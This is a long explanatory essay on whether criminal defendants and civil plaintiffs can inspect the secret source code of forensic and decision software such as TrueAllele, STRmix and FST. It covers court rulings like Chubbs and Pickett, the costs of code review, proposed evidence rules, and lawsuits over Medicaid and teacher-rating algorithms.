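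The difference between the first row and the rest probably matters most to a jury. A 1 in 10,000 statistic would leave about 100 possible contributors among a million men. Even the lowest likelihood ratio would turn odds of a million to one against Chubbs having contributed into odds of about 5,400 to 1 that he did. Higher ratios add little, because a mislabeled sample or a programming error is far more likely than one in a quintillion.

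The table also helps Cybergenetics, because separate teams wrote these programs and a mistake in TrueAllele's code alone can't explain why the others also implicate Chubbs. Several of the other programs have public code that a defense expert can run for free. But Perlin chose the comparison and published it years after the court dispute, and programs can share a wrong assumption, such as one about the number of contributors.

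### How Chubbs lost access to the code

Typically, the defense asks the prosecution for the software's source code, and the prosecution replies that only the vendor has it. The defense then subpoenas the vendor, which claims trade-secret privilege, and the court asks the defense to show why it needs the code.

Chubbs's lawyer asked for the code in November 2013. Prosecutors forwarded the request to Cybergenetics, which refused. The company offered to run some extra tests on data from the defense and to demonstrate the program to defense experts, but not to supply a working copy, which cost $60,000. Because the company was in Pennsylvania, the lawyer had to get subpoena orders from courts there and in California. Perlin did not appear, and the California judge issued an order for his arrest but did not put it into effect.

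The judge decided in July 2014 that Chubbs could not properly cross-examine Perlin without the code. Perlin brought an encrypted copy to court the following month. The judge offered a protective order that would have let named people see the code and barred them from sharing it, but warned that some of it would be revealed at trial. Prosecutors then refused to hand over the code, and the judge excluded the TrueAllele results.

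The California Court of Appeal overturned the disclosure orders in January 2015. California's privilege lets the owner of a trade secret withhold it unless secrecy would "conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". The court applied a three-step test from *Bridgestone/Firestone*, a civil case:

1. The owner shows that the information is a trade secret.
2. The party that wants it makes a "particularized showing" that it is relevant and necessary to the case.
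3. The owner explains why a protective order would not be protection enough.

Chubbs argued that in criminal cases the statute entitled the owner only to a protective order and, where necessary, a closed courtroom. The judges replied that forcing disclosure of a secret, even on those terms, made "no sense" if the defense had not shown that the secret mattered.

Chubbs failed at the second step. His expert, Allan Jamieson, declared that access to the code was the only satisfactory way to assess the analysis, but he did not explain how he would use the code. Chubbs already had the patents, manuals and published articles. The court also held that the constitutional right to confront witnesses applies at trial and does not entitle a defendant to privileged material beforehand.

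According to his lawyer, the DNA was the only evidence connecting Chubbs to the victim. He pleaded no contest in 2016 and received a sentence of seven years and eight months, so no jury evaluated the TrueAllele result.

### Showing a need for something unseen

The obvious objection is that this test is circular. If a bug inflates the likelihood ratio, the best proof that the defense needs the code is in the code itself, which the owner will not release until the defense proves that need.

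Some defendants can satisfy the test, so the objection is too strong if it means that nobody can. The court asked Jamieson how the code would bear on the program's reliability, which doesn't require identifying a bug. An expert can answer by explaining what a review involves, which documents it requires, and what kinds of error ordinary tests miss. But only someone who has reviewed similar software can write such an answer, and owners seldom allow those reviews. The test therefore favors defendants who can find one of the few such experts and pay for many hours of work before they know whether they will see anything.

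Perlin replies that the code doesn't matter. Cybergenetics has said in a statement that testing a program on input data establishes its reliability, and that its source code cannot be tested this way. Perlin says defense experts may run TrueAllele for free. On this view, courts should judge the program by whether it gives the right results.

A program's likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against. The New Jersey court considered this a strong reason to inspect the code, and contrasted it with breath tests, which a blood sample can check. The court may have gone too far, because an examiner can check a program's ratios in bulk. If they are sound, no more than about 1 in 1,000 people who did not contribute to a sample should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. The examiner can run the program on 100,000 known non-contributors and see whether many more than 100 get a ratio that high.

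This kind of counting works for moderate ratios, but checking the figure of 1.62 quintillion would require about 200 million times as many non-contributors as there are people alive. Good results on one kind of sample also don't guarantee good results on another, since software can run different code for an unusual input. Testing can show that a program separates contributors from non-contributors in mixtures like those tested, but it can't confirm the enormous number that the jury hears.

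### The equal ignorance of the judge in *Loomis*

*State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin, 2016) concerned a COMPAS score that a judge had consulted at sentencing, rather than evidence of guilt. Northpointe treated COMPAS as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighted the factors in the score. Eric Loomis argued that sentencing him with the help of a secret formula violated his right to due process.

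The Wisconsin Supreme Court approved the use of COMPAS in Loomis's sentencing. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, a critique of the privilege, Wexler reports that the court found no due process violation partly because the sentencing judge had no more access to the secret than Loomis did. This reasoning treats due process as a matter of equal access between judge and defendant. But the judge's lack of access doesn't help a defendant challenge a score, and if the weights were wrong, neither of them could have discovered it.

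The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. According to Ram, the federal government had advised it to decline but acknowledged that some uses of an undisclosed risk algorithm might raise constitutional problems.

### The different result in *Pickett*

Corey Pickett's case began in April 2017, when two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The officers chased and arrested Pickett and another man. Police found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Ordinary DNA analysis linked him to the mask but did not work on the samples from the guns, so prosecutors sent those samples to Cybergenetics. The company's TrueAllele software identified Pickett as a source of DNA on the revolver and did not link the other man to any sample.

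New Jersey judges hold a *Frye* hearing on new scientific evidence to decide whether the relevant experts generally accept the method. Perlin testified at the hearing for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defense requested the source code, records of bugs and changes, and other development documents. The trial judge refused in June 2020.

In February 2021, the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court reversed that decision. It held that a defendant who shows a particularized need may see the code of new probabilistic genotyping software under a protective order. The court said judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's secrets, and anything else particular to the case.

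Pickett had to show less under New Jersey's "particularized need" test than Chubbs did under California's similar-sounding one. He needed a rational basis for disclosure, whereas Chubbs had to make the code look essential to a fair result. New Jersey also has unusually broad rules on disclosure in criminal cases. Its Supreme Court had ordered the maker of a breath test to release its code in *State v. Chun* (2008), and that precedent bound the judges in Pickett's case.

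Pickett's evidence was also much better. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who had reviewed the code of two similar programs, wrote a 24-page declaration explaining what he would examine and why. The judges contrasted this with *Ghigliotty*, a 2020 ballistics case in which they had set aside a disclosure order because nothing concrete in the record supported it. They also gave weight to the serious flaws found in the two other DNA programs after courts allowed access to their code.

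Most of the opinion is about whether validation studies could replace a review. Cybergenetics and crime laboratories had conducted 36 such studies, seven of which were published in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of the seven and was thanked for his guidance in the other. None of the studies tested whether the code correctly implemented the method. Upturn, a nonprofit that filed a brief, added that the version used on Pickett's samples was newer than every study.

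Eighteen courts had already refused to order independent review of TrueAllele's code, but the Appellate Division called their rulings a "house of cards". The first court, in Pennsylvania in 2012, had relied on two studies without mentioning that Perlin took part in both, and later courts had relied on its ruling.

This is the advantage that Galanter expects repeat players to build up over many cases. Perlin's declaration to the New Jersey court described source code in the same words as his California declaration five years earlier. The defense could match him in *Pickett* because it had repeat players too, and few defendants get as much free help as it did. A state public defender argued the appeal, with support from the Innocence Project, the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey, and others. The Legal Aid Society of New York contributed what it had learned from fighting over another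 program's code.

New Jersey's attorney general reasonably asked that both experts testify about the need for the code before the judges ruled, which would have let prosecutors question Adams. The judges thought the written record was enough and noted that the state had not asked the trial court for this testimony.

By then the argument was largely about the terms of access. Prosecutors offered an inspection, but wanted $1 million in automatic damages for any mishandling, even accidental, and $3 million in liability insurance. The judges found no comparable order in any case, and noted that a model order for patent lawsuits in the federal court covering Silicon Valley has no such penalty. An expert hired by a public defender could not accept these conditions, so the offer was close to a refusal.

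### Should the privilege exist in criminal cases?

Wexler argues for abolishing the trade-secret privilege in criminal cases and having courts protect trade secrets only with protective orders. Defendants would then not face a special burden just because the evidence they want is commercially valuable. Perlin has not answered her point by point, but he responds to most of her argument in his declarations and lectures.

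At least 21 states have written a trade-secret privilege into their rules of evidence, but Wexler cites a scholar who found that authorities in the mid-twentieth century seemed to think no such privilege existed. Courts instead had discretion to prevent needless disclosure. This history weakens any claim that trade-secret owners are defending a long-established right, though the privilege could still be a good rule even if it is recent.

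A second premise is that trade secret law exists to stop rivals from taking a company's work, and defendants are not rivals. Wexler thinks the privilege gives owners more protection than that law does. Perlin worries that the code might reach others after the defendant's expert has seen it. He told the California court that Cybergenetics had spent millions of dollars over 20 years developing TrueAllele and that anyone with the code could easily copy it. By his count, at least ten other groups had developed similar software.

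A protective order can exclude experts who work for competitors, as both sides proposed in *Pickett*. Some risk of a leak remains, and it grows with the number of reviews. If each review had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a leak, 200 reviews would have an 18 percent chance of causing at least one. But the same risk exists in civil lawsuits, where courts regularly order companies to disclose source code under similar protective orders.

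Wexler's third premise, which seems to be her strongest, is that protective orders make the privilege unnecessary. Perlin has partly conceded it. Ram describes the trial of Billy Ray Johnson, who received life without parole in California in 2015. His lawyer offered to sign a protective order, but Perlin refused to release the code, and the judge admitted the TrueAllele results. In 2022, however, Perlin said that Cybergenetics had given defendants its code under "suitable" protective orders. If the company can share its code this way without being ruined, the dispute is about which terms are suitable, and a judge can settle that without a privilege.

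Perlin also warns that weaker secrecy would discourage people from developing forensic software, especially since the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* made software harder to patent. The main evidence against him is STRmix. Its owner had already produced the program's code in court when a lawyers' association in *Pickett* called it TrueAllele's leading competitor. But one company's survival doesn't prove that others would invest as much. Ram suggests that governments, the main buyers of these tools, could make up for lost secrecy with grants, prizes or better contracts, and require disclosure in return.

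Perlin accuses defense lawyers of demanding the code as a "gambit", asking for something the company won't release in the hope that the judge will exclude strong evidence when it refuses. Defense lawyers do have this incentive, and in *Chubbs* the trial judge did exclude the results. But the tactic works only if the company refuses. If it discloses the code on fair terms, its evidence stays in the case and the defense has to find a real flaw.

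Finally, Perlin points out that TrueAllele helps defendants. He counts about 200 cases in which the defense used it, and ten exonerations. This is a good reason not to ban such software or lightly exclude its results. It is only weak support for the privilege, because prosecutors have just as much reason to check TrueAllele when a defendant relies on it. The Appellate Division made the same point in a footnote.

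### The law in late 2026

There is still no national rule, so a defendant's access depends on the state and the judge. *Pickett* binds trial judges only in New Jersey. In 2018, after *Chubbs*, another California appeals court overturned an order to produce STRmix's program, source code and internal validation studies, according to Justia's summary of *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)*. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld the use of TrueAllele although the defense had not seen its code.

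The most prominent attempt at a federal rule would have done little about trade-secret claims. In August 2025 a committee of the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707, which would have required "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the standards for expert testimony. It was meant for cases such as a police officer reporting a face-recognition match without knowing how the program works. In *Chubbs* and *Pickett* Perlin was himself the expert, so the rule would not have applied to similar evidence even in federal court.

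The draft drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) describes the reaction as mixed. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some thought there was not yet a problem to solve. The American Civil Liberties Union, among others, replied that prosecutors were already using AI evidence without experts.

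The committee, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, redrafted the rule in May 2026 to cover only artificial intelligence. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced its result, with exceptions for other convincing proof. Under its explanatory note, judges would consider whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system and whether the opposing side has access to it. This would not give anyone a right to the code, but secrecy would become a reason to doubt the evidence, to the disadvantage of the side offering it. According to the note, validation studies showing a low error rate may also be enough, which is close to Perlin's position.

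The redraft has not moved forward. The judiciary's senior rules committee decided in June to take no action for now, as Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* recounts, and the evidence committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin wants to treat AI statements as hearsay instead, according to an abstract in Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Judges would then exclude such statements unless an exception applied. Furman's committee had doubted that the hearsay rule fits, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

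Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, which would give defendants access to the source code of software used to analyze the evidence against them. Representatives Mark Takano and Dwight Evans reintroduced it in 2021 and again in February 2024, according to Takano's office (*Black Box Algorithms’ Use in Criminal Justice System Tackled by Bill*, 2024). It would also require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write testing standards for forensic software used by federal law enforcement, according to Slashdot's *New Bill Would Let Defendants Inspect Algorithms Used Against Them In Court*. Combining the two makes sense because testing and code review catch different errors, and public testing would spare each defendant from paying for the same experiments. The 2024 bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

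## Reading the code after a court orders it opened

Corey Pickett's lawyers won access to TrueAllele's source code in February 2021, but the judges did not address who would pay an expert to read it. The value of that access depended on how many hours an expert could spend on the code and what the inspection terms allowed.

### How long it takes to read 170,000 lines

Mark Perlin of Cybergenetics supplied the best-known estimate himself. According to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, he declared that TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code in MATLAB, a language for numerical work, and that a few dozen lines could take hours to decipher. At ten lines an hour, he calculated, one person would need about eight and a half years:

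170,000 lines ÷ 10 lines per hour = 17,000 hours = 8.5 years of 2,000 working hours

At an illustrative $250 an hour, that would cost $4.25 million.

Adams and Matthews (2021), in *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews*, estimated that a careful reader could cover about 200 lines an hour, 20 times Perlin's figure. They were experts for the defense in *United States v. Ellis*, a federal case in Pittsburgh about a handgun found in a car. At their rate, reading the code would take 850 hours and cost $212,500. Neither estimate comes from timing anyone reading TrueAllele's code. Perlin knows how dense his code is, but he also had a reason to make a review look hopeless. The faster rate comes from a study of software reviews in general and may be too fast for mathematical code. At 50 lines an hour, the review would cost $850,000.

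The New Jersey judges used Perlin's estimate against the prosecution. They reasoned that if the code takes more than eight years to read, being allowed to look at it and take handwritten notes is not meaningful access.

Experts don't read a program this large from first line to last. Adams and Matthews describe two kinds of inspection. In a static inspection, the expert reads selected parts of the code and uses tools that flag likely errors and trace how one part depends on another. In a dynamic inspection, the expert runs the program, pauses it at a chosen step and watches the numbers change. To learn how TrueAllele handled drop-out in a swab from a gun, for example, an expert could run that swab's data and stop at the relevant calculation. A dynamic inspection requires a working copy of the program, with all its supporting files, on a computer where the expert can install software.

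Experts can also use internal records to decide where to look. In a Nebraska case, Cybergenetics disclosed a 46-page log of changes to one component of TrueAllele, and the word "bug" appears in it 101 times. Adams and Matthews don't expect all of those bugs to have reached casework, but they complained that the company had given them no such log in *Ellis*.

A targeted review is cheaper, but it can't show that the rest of the program is sound. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reports that Matthews and another computer scientist, Mats Heimdahl, told the court in *Ellis* to expect about six flaws per 1,000 lines of code. That would mean about 1,020 flaws in TrueAllele. The rate is an average for software, and most flaws are probably harmless. Still, if they were spread evenly, an expert who read the most relevant 5 percent of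 the code would not see about 970 of them.

### The terms of inspection

Cybergenetics first offered to let Pickett's expert inspect the code at a time and place the company chose, under video surveillance and with a company representative watching. The expert could view the code on a computer that accepted no storage devices, and had to hand over any notes afterward. During negotiations, the prosecution dropped the demands for the notes, "significant fees" for inspections, and the participation of the company's lawyers. It still required supervision, limited note-taking to pen and paper, and kept the $1 million penalty for mishandling the code.

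Adams objected that he couldn't compile or run the code under these terms. A ban on email would also have kept him from consulting biologists and statisticians about what he saw.

Handwriting protects the company against leaks by making copying slow, but it slows the examiner just as much. The defense proposed instead that the code stay on a computer supplied by Cybergenetics, where the expert could use analysis software and capture the lines needed for a report. Anyone who willfully broke the order would face civil and criminal sanctions. This seems better for both sides because it restricts where the code can go without forcing the expert to work at something like Perlin's ten lines an hour.

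Legal risk can also stop a review that has already begun. Accurso's *The Clash Between Closed-Source Forensic Tools and the Confrontation Clause* describes a Washington State defendant who obtained the code of Dräger's Alcotest 9510, a breath-testing device, in 2015. Two software engineers working for the defense reported that the device could give inflated readings under some conditions. After they presented their report, but not the code, at a conference of defense lawyers, Dräger accused them of violating the protective order. The lawyer who had hired them disagreed, but they abandoned the unfinished review under threat of litigation.

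### What happened after the *Pickett* ruling

The prosecutors in *Pickett* asked the court to reconsider. According to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*, they cited eight cases from elsewhere and argued that other courts had rejected similar claims after hearing experts cross-examined. The trial judge nevertheless issued a protective order on March 1, 2021. By then the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania (2021) had quoted *Pickett* when it ordered disclosure to Lafon Ellis, also under a protective order.

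Even then, the defense teams in both cases learned that they would get the code on a read-only iPad and could take notes only with pen and paper. They objected and won an electronic copy they could run and test, The Markup reported that month.

Prosecutors then asked New Jersey's highest court to hear an appeal. Their motion of March 22, 2021 is the last entry for the case in *TrueAllele® Source Code*, Cybergenetics' own list of disputes over its code. The list doesn't give the outcome of the appeal or of any review. It shows that a Georgia court refused a defendant access in February 2026, five years after *Pickett*.

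A review can help the company even if the public never learns the findings. In *Anderson*, a later federal case in Pennsylvania, the defense acknowledged in its own motion that Cybergenetics had let earlier defense experts see the code, according to Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*. Such access makes the company look open, although it doesn't show a judge whether the code is correct.

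### The undisclosed function in New York's software

The Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) is the clearest example of what a code review can find. New York City's medical examiner developed it and used it in thousands of prosecutions. In 2016, a federal judge in *United States v. Johnson* ordered the laboratory to disclose the code to the defense, and Adams examined it under a protective order.

He discovered that FST sometimes left a locus out of its calculation without notifying the analyst. It did this when the frequencies of the alleles detected at that locus added up to more than 0.97, which suggests that the sample contains nearly every allele people carry there and that the locus does little to distinguish one person from another. But omitting a locus with a ratio of 0.5 would double the combined ratio reported against the defendant. Heimdahl and Matthews told the New Jersey court that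 the function tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

The laboratory had added the function to deal with a defect it noticed after finishing its validation studies. According to Adams and Matthews, the article about FST that it then submitted to a peer-reviewed journal mentioned neither the defect nor the change. Courts were therefore relying on studies of a program that differed from the one in use, and reading those studies more carefully would not have revealed the difference.

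Adams's finding was of limited use to other defendants while the protective order kept the code secret. EFF, a digital-rights group, recounts that ProPublica journalists later persuaded the judge to make the code public. The journalists posted it online for anyone to examine.

The laboratory stood by the science behind FST. It began using STRmix in casework in January 2017, according to a validation report by NYC OCME, the medical examiner's office. The Legal Aid Society attributes the switch to the bugs in FST. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. The figure of thousands of prosecutions isn't a count of wrong results, because the function changed the ratio only in some circumstances.

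### The errors in STRmix

STRmix's developers deny that anyone found its errors by reading the code. The program is nonetheless often cited alongside FST as proof that opening code exposes errors, and the judges in *Pickett* treated it that way. In a reply to the ruling, STRmix (2021) reports that users or developers noticed three of the 14 faults known at the time because of odd results, and found the other eleven by calculating intermediate steps separately and comparing the answers.

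Outside experts had inspected the code three times without finding a fault that affected its performance, although some were present. The developers have an obvious interest in this account. But the New Jersey judges conceded elsewhere in their opinion that STRmix's errors were first found through testing.

By May 2024 the number of known faults had reached fifteen, according to STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*. The developers say roughly half are minor or usually change the likelihood ratio by less than a factor of ten. One of the more serious faults occurred when a simulation ran for more than 2,147,483,647 steps, the most the program could count. The program could then produce a ratio below 1 for someone who had contributed to the sample. The developers had once fixed this fault, then accidentally reintroduced it while making the code more efficient.

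Only one of the fifteen faults has a count of affected cases. Heimdahl and Matthews told the New Jersey court that it affected 60 criminal cases in Queensland, Australia, and led to new ratios in 24 of them. The developers reply that it changed the result in only some of the 60, and that the laboratory amended all 24 statements before the cases reached court. In some of the 24, the reported figure stayed the same because Australian laboratories report any ratio above 100 billion as 100 billion. A search of more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand found 22 instances of the fault, or about one in 900.

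Reading and testing seem to catch different problems. A tester can spot a wrong number if there is another number to compare it with, which is how most of STRmix's faults were found. The function in FST's code did what its programmers wanted, and the problem was that nobody outside the laboratory knew about it. A defendant who can afford only one method has to guess which kind of problem is more likely.

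Some defendants don't get a full review even when the vendor offers access. Defense teams can inspect STRmix's code if they sign a nondisclosure agreement. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, a quadruple-murder case, the defense called computer scientists who said a comprehensive review was essential, but the judge, Lemieux (2025), points out that none of them had completed one for the hearing. He admitted the STRmix results after twelve days of testimony and argument. The defense has argued that a review by one side's expert can't replace independent checks of the software. That is reasonable as engineering, but it left the defense relying on criticism of STRmix's documentation against seven prosecution experts, some of whom had helped develop the program.

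### Who pays for the defense's expert

In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give a poor defendant access to a psychiatrist if sanity will be a significant issue at trial. It reasoned that a trial is unfair without "the raw materials integral to the building of an effective defense", a phrase the New Jersey judges quoted in *Pickett*. Many courts have since applied *Ake* to other kinds of expert. But a defendant must first show the judge why the defense needs an expert, which is hard for the same reason Chubbs struggled to show why he needed the code.

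The federal Criminal Justice Act also limits an expert's fee in a noncapital case to $2,400, a ceiling that rises with federal pay. At $250 an hour, that pays for less than ten hours, enough to read about 1,900 lines at the defense's speed, or 1 percent of TrueAllele. Any serious review of the code therefore requires a judge to approve a higher fee for work of "unusual character or duration", and the chief judge of the regional appeals court to agree.

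State limits have sometimes been lower, and a lawyer's mistake about them can be disastrous. Anthony Ray Hinton faced the death penalty in Alabama based on firearms evidence. His lawyer hired an expert he knew to be inadequate because he believed he could spend no more than $1,000, a limit the state had already abolished. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the lawyer's failure to ask for more money fell below the constitutional standard. Alabama released Hinton the following year, after nearly thirty years in prison.

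Public defenders can spread some costs over many clients. The Legal Aid Society in New York has lawyers who specialize in DNA evidence, and a federal public defender represented Ellis. Nonprofits, law schools and commercial firms also help. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic filed Upturn's brief in *Pickett* (*Clinic Files Brief for Upturn on Probabilistic Genotyping*, 2020), and Sidley Austin, a large commercial firm, represented Heimdahl and Matthews. But these groups mostly contribute legal argument, while a code review needs programmers, and the same few people keep appearing. Adams, for example, examined the code of FST and STRmix and gave evidence about TrueAllele in Nebraska, New Jersey and Pennsylvania.

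The prosecution can more easily spread its costs across cases. One state agency spent more than $300,000 on STRmix in 2014, according to records obtained by EPIC, a privacy group. Over 1,000 cases, that would come to about $300 each. Vendors also help in court. Forensic Magazine reports that TrueAllele has been through more than 50 admissibility hearings and that its vendor, Cybergenetics, helps trial lawyers prepare and gives them hundreds of exhibits.

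Cybergenetics also helps defendants by screening DNA evidence for free. Forensic Magazine's *DNA Matters* describes a capital case in which the company processed more than a hundred items for the defense. It found three times as many matches as the county laboratory had, including three times as many to the defendant. The screening can help a defendant whom the evidence clears, but relying on it means assuming that the program is reliable.

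Prosecutors or defendants had used TrueAllele in more than 850 criminal cases by 2021. If those cases shared one review, the 850 hours needed to read all of its code at the defense's speed would come to only about one hour, or $250, per case. But the order proposed in *Pickett*, like many protective orders, limited the use of the code to that one case. Such limits reduce the risk of a leak but require the next defendant to pay for the same work again.

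### Whether AI has made code review cheaper

AI models can now find serious flaws in code that people have inspected for decades. Security researchers already use them to audit open-source software, whose developers publish the code for anyone to read.

Having an AI model read TrueAllele's code once would cost about $17. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text, and the program is about 1.7 million tokens long, assuming ten tokens a line and an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. A hundred readings would cost less than the federal ceiling on an expert's fee.

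Checking the model's findings would cost much more. Suppose it reported 1,020 possible flaws, the number that Heimdahl and Matthews's average implies, and an expert spent an hour on each. The expert's bill would be $255,000, more than for reading the whole program at 200 lines an hour. A model could reduce that bill by running tests to see which flaws change a likelihood ratio, but only with a working copy of the program. A security researcher can often prove a flaw by breaking into a test machine, but a statistician would still have to judge whether leaving out a locus was a mistake or a defensible choice.

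These savings are available only to people who are allowed to run such tools on the code. Researchers who audit open-source software don't need permission. An expert bound by a protective order usually can't send the code to an AI company, because that would disclose it to an outsider. Running a model on the inspection computer would avoid this, but the expert would need a powerful enough machine and the right to install software on it. A read-only iPad rules out both options, while Cybergenetics can use any model on its own code.

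## Discovery fights over algorithms in civil lawsuits

In the discovery stage of a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents, data and testimony without showing the particular need that Corey Pickett had to show before he could see any code. The main limit is money, though a federal rule also ties the amount of discovery partly to the value of the case.

### From a request to a protective order

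A plaintiff must state a plausible claim before getting any discovery, so the plaintiff has to write the complaint from whatever is visible outside the company.

If the case survives, the plaintiff sends the owner written requests, and the owner normally has 30 days to hand over the material or object. The lawyers must try to resolve any objections before the plaintiff can ask the judge to compel an answer. Judges usually order disclosure of trade secrets under a protective order rather than refuse it. The table gives an illustrative bill for a plaintiff who wants to know whether a hiring program discriminates.

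| Step | Work for the plaintiff's side | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the requests | 30 lawyer hours at $400 | $12,000 |
| Fighting objections | 100 lawyer hours at $400 | $40,000 |
| Negotiating a protective order | 20 lawyer hours at $400 | $8,000 |
| Reading 40,000 documents | 800 reviewer hours at $100 | $80,000 |
| Analyzing the data | 200 expert hours at $300 | $60,000 |
| Total | | $200,000 |

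The owner pays to find and copy the material, and Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure protects it from excessive demands. The material must be relevant, free of any privilege, and "proportional to the needs of the case". Six considerations decide what is proportional, as listed in U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025):

1. how important the issues are
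2. how much money is in dispute
3. which side has better access to the information
4. what resources each side has
5. how much the discovery would help to resolve the case
6. whether its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit

A rejected applicant who lost $20,000 in wages would not spend $200,000 to recover them. Even if a lawyer and an expert worked for free, the judge might refuse her the data if extracting six years of applicant records would cost the owner $100,000, five times her claim. A judge would more readily order the owner to produce just the applicant's file and score, but one person's score can't reveal a gap between groups. If 10,000 such applicants sued together, their claims would total $200 million, and the same extraction would cost 0.05 percent of that.

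A judge can allow costly discovery in a civil rights case even when little money is at stake. *The Proportionality Principle* reports that courts have played down the fourth consideration, the parties' resources, which might seem to help a poor plaintiff against a rich owner. It cites *Salazar v. McDonald's*, where the court thought the money available for discovery essentially irrelevant. The rule's drafters wanted judges to apply the limits evenhandedly, so that neither side could use discovery to wear the other down.

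### Lawsuits against public agencies

In 2011, Idaho cut the Medicaid budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities. Some of them contacted Richard Eppink, the legal director of the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group. Eppink told Stanley (2017, *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*) that he had expected the state to give its reasons when he asked. The state replied that its formula was a trade secret. The ACLU sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the judge ordered disclosure within a couple of weeks.

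The formula turned out to be a spreadsheet. For one plaintiff, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and adjusted the total for her other needs. The ACLU hired experts to examine the formula and the data behind it, and Eppink estimated that testing it cost "probably $50,000".

The state started with 3,512 records when it built the tool, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). It discarded about 1,300 as plainly erroneous and many more for unmatched identity numbers or missing payments. One record listed a budget of $24 million. The software used only 733 records, or 21 percent. The judge put the unused share at 66 percent, which fits these figures only if the total excludes the first 1,300 discarded. State officials estimated that the tool set inadequate budgets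 for 10 to 15 percent of participants. They knew it needed recalibrating every year but had not recalibrated it.

The judge ruled that the tool was unreliable enough to violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He left the two sides to work out the experts' disagreement about how to fix it.

An injunction had meanwhile restored about $30 million a year in benefits to a class of about 4,000 people, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. That averages $7,500 a year each, so nobody in the class would have paid for a $50,000 test alone. The injunction was based on the state's failure to explain the cuts, which the lawyers could show without proving that the formula was wrong.

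A civil rights statute lets judges make a losing state pay the other side's lawyers. The Idaho judge awarded $400,234.26 for four years of work. The state wanted to postpone $173,547.50 of this, including fees for investigating the budget tool, but the judge said that understanding the tool had been crucial to the plaintiffs' success. Still, the ACLU had to fund the work for years without knowing whether it would win.

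The public learned a lot from *K.W.* The 2016 decision describes the tool's failings in detail, and the *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) gave every participant the right to inspect and copy the models, software and data. Idaho then considered replacing the tool with an assessment used in 20 states and the District of Columbia, whose publisher doesn't let Medicaid recipients read the manual. The state asked the court to keep the manual secret and lost. Idaho had agreed to finish a fair system by 2020, but the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* reports that it still hadn't in 2024.

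The lawsuit also stopped some scrutiny. A state manager testified that Idaho had intended to test the tool regularly, but lawyers advised it to halt testing while the case continued. A test that found errors would have given the plaintiffs more evidence.

A similar dispute arose in Arkansas after the state replaced nurses' judgment in 2016 with an algorithm that decided how many hours of home care disabled people received. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, a legal aid lawyer's own account, says that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the program faced cuts. Seven recipients sued through Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents poor clients for free. They alleged that their hours had fallen by an average of 43 percent, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's opinion in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

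Testimony in the case revealed that a software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes, and that a mistake in coding cerebral palsy had produced wrong results for hundreds of people, in most cases reducing their hours. State officials defended the new assessment as more objective and said that many people had gained hours. But *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* reports that recipients complained the state could not produce data on either the increases or the cuts.

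Judge Wendell Griffen barred the formula in May 2018 because the state had not given adequate public notice before using it (Associated Press, 2018), so the plaintiffs did not need those errors to win. Three other disabled residents later sued over cuts in the program that followed. The state settled for $460,000 and agreed to make changes, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

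A labor union paid for the third case. The Houston school district rated teachers with SAS software that compared their students' progress on tests with the state average. The district aimed to remove at least 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The Houston Federation of Teachers, which had over 6,100 members, sued together with nine teachers.

SAS kept its source code secret even from the district, and the district never checked the scores. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas's *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the union's expert could not reproduce the scores despite having far more access to the code than any teacher. Each teacher's score also depended on everyone else's. The district had told teachers it would not correct one score alone, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district and the other scores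 might change.

The judge let the teachers' main claim go to trial because they could lose their jobs over scores they had no meaningful way to check. He thought the proper remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". He rejected the claim that the scores were irrational, and one of the union's own experts conceded there was good evidence that the scores tracked teachers' effect on test results. The case established that teachers could not check their scores but did not settle how accurate the scores were.

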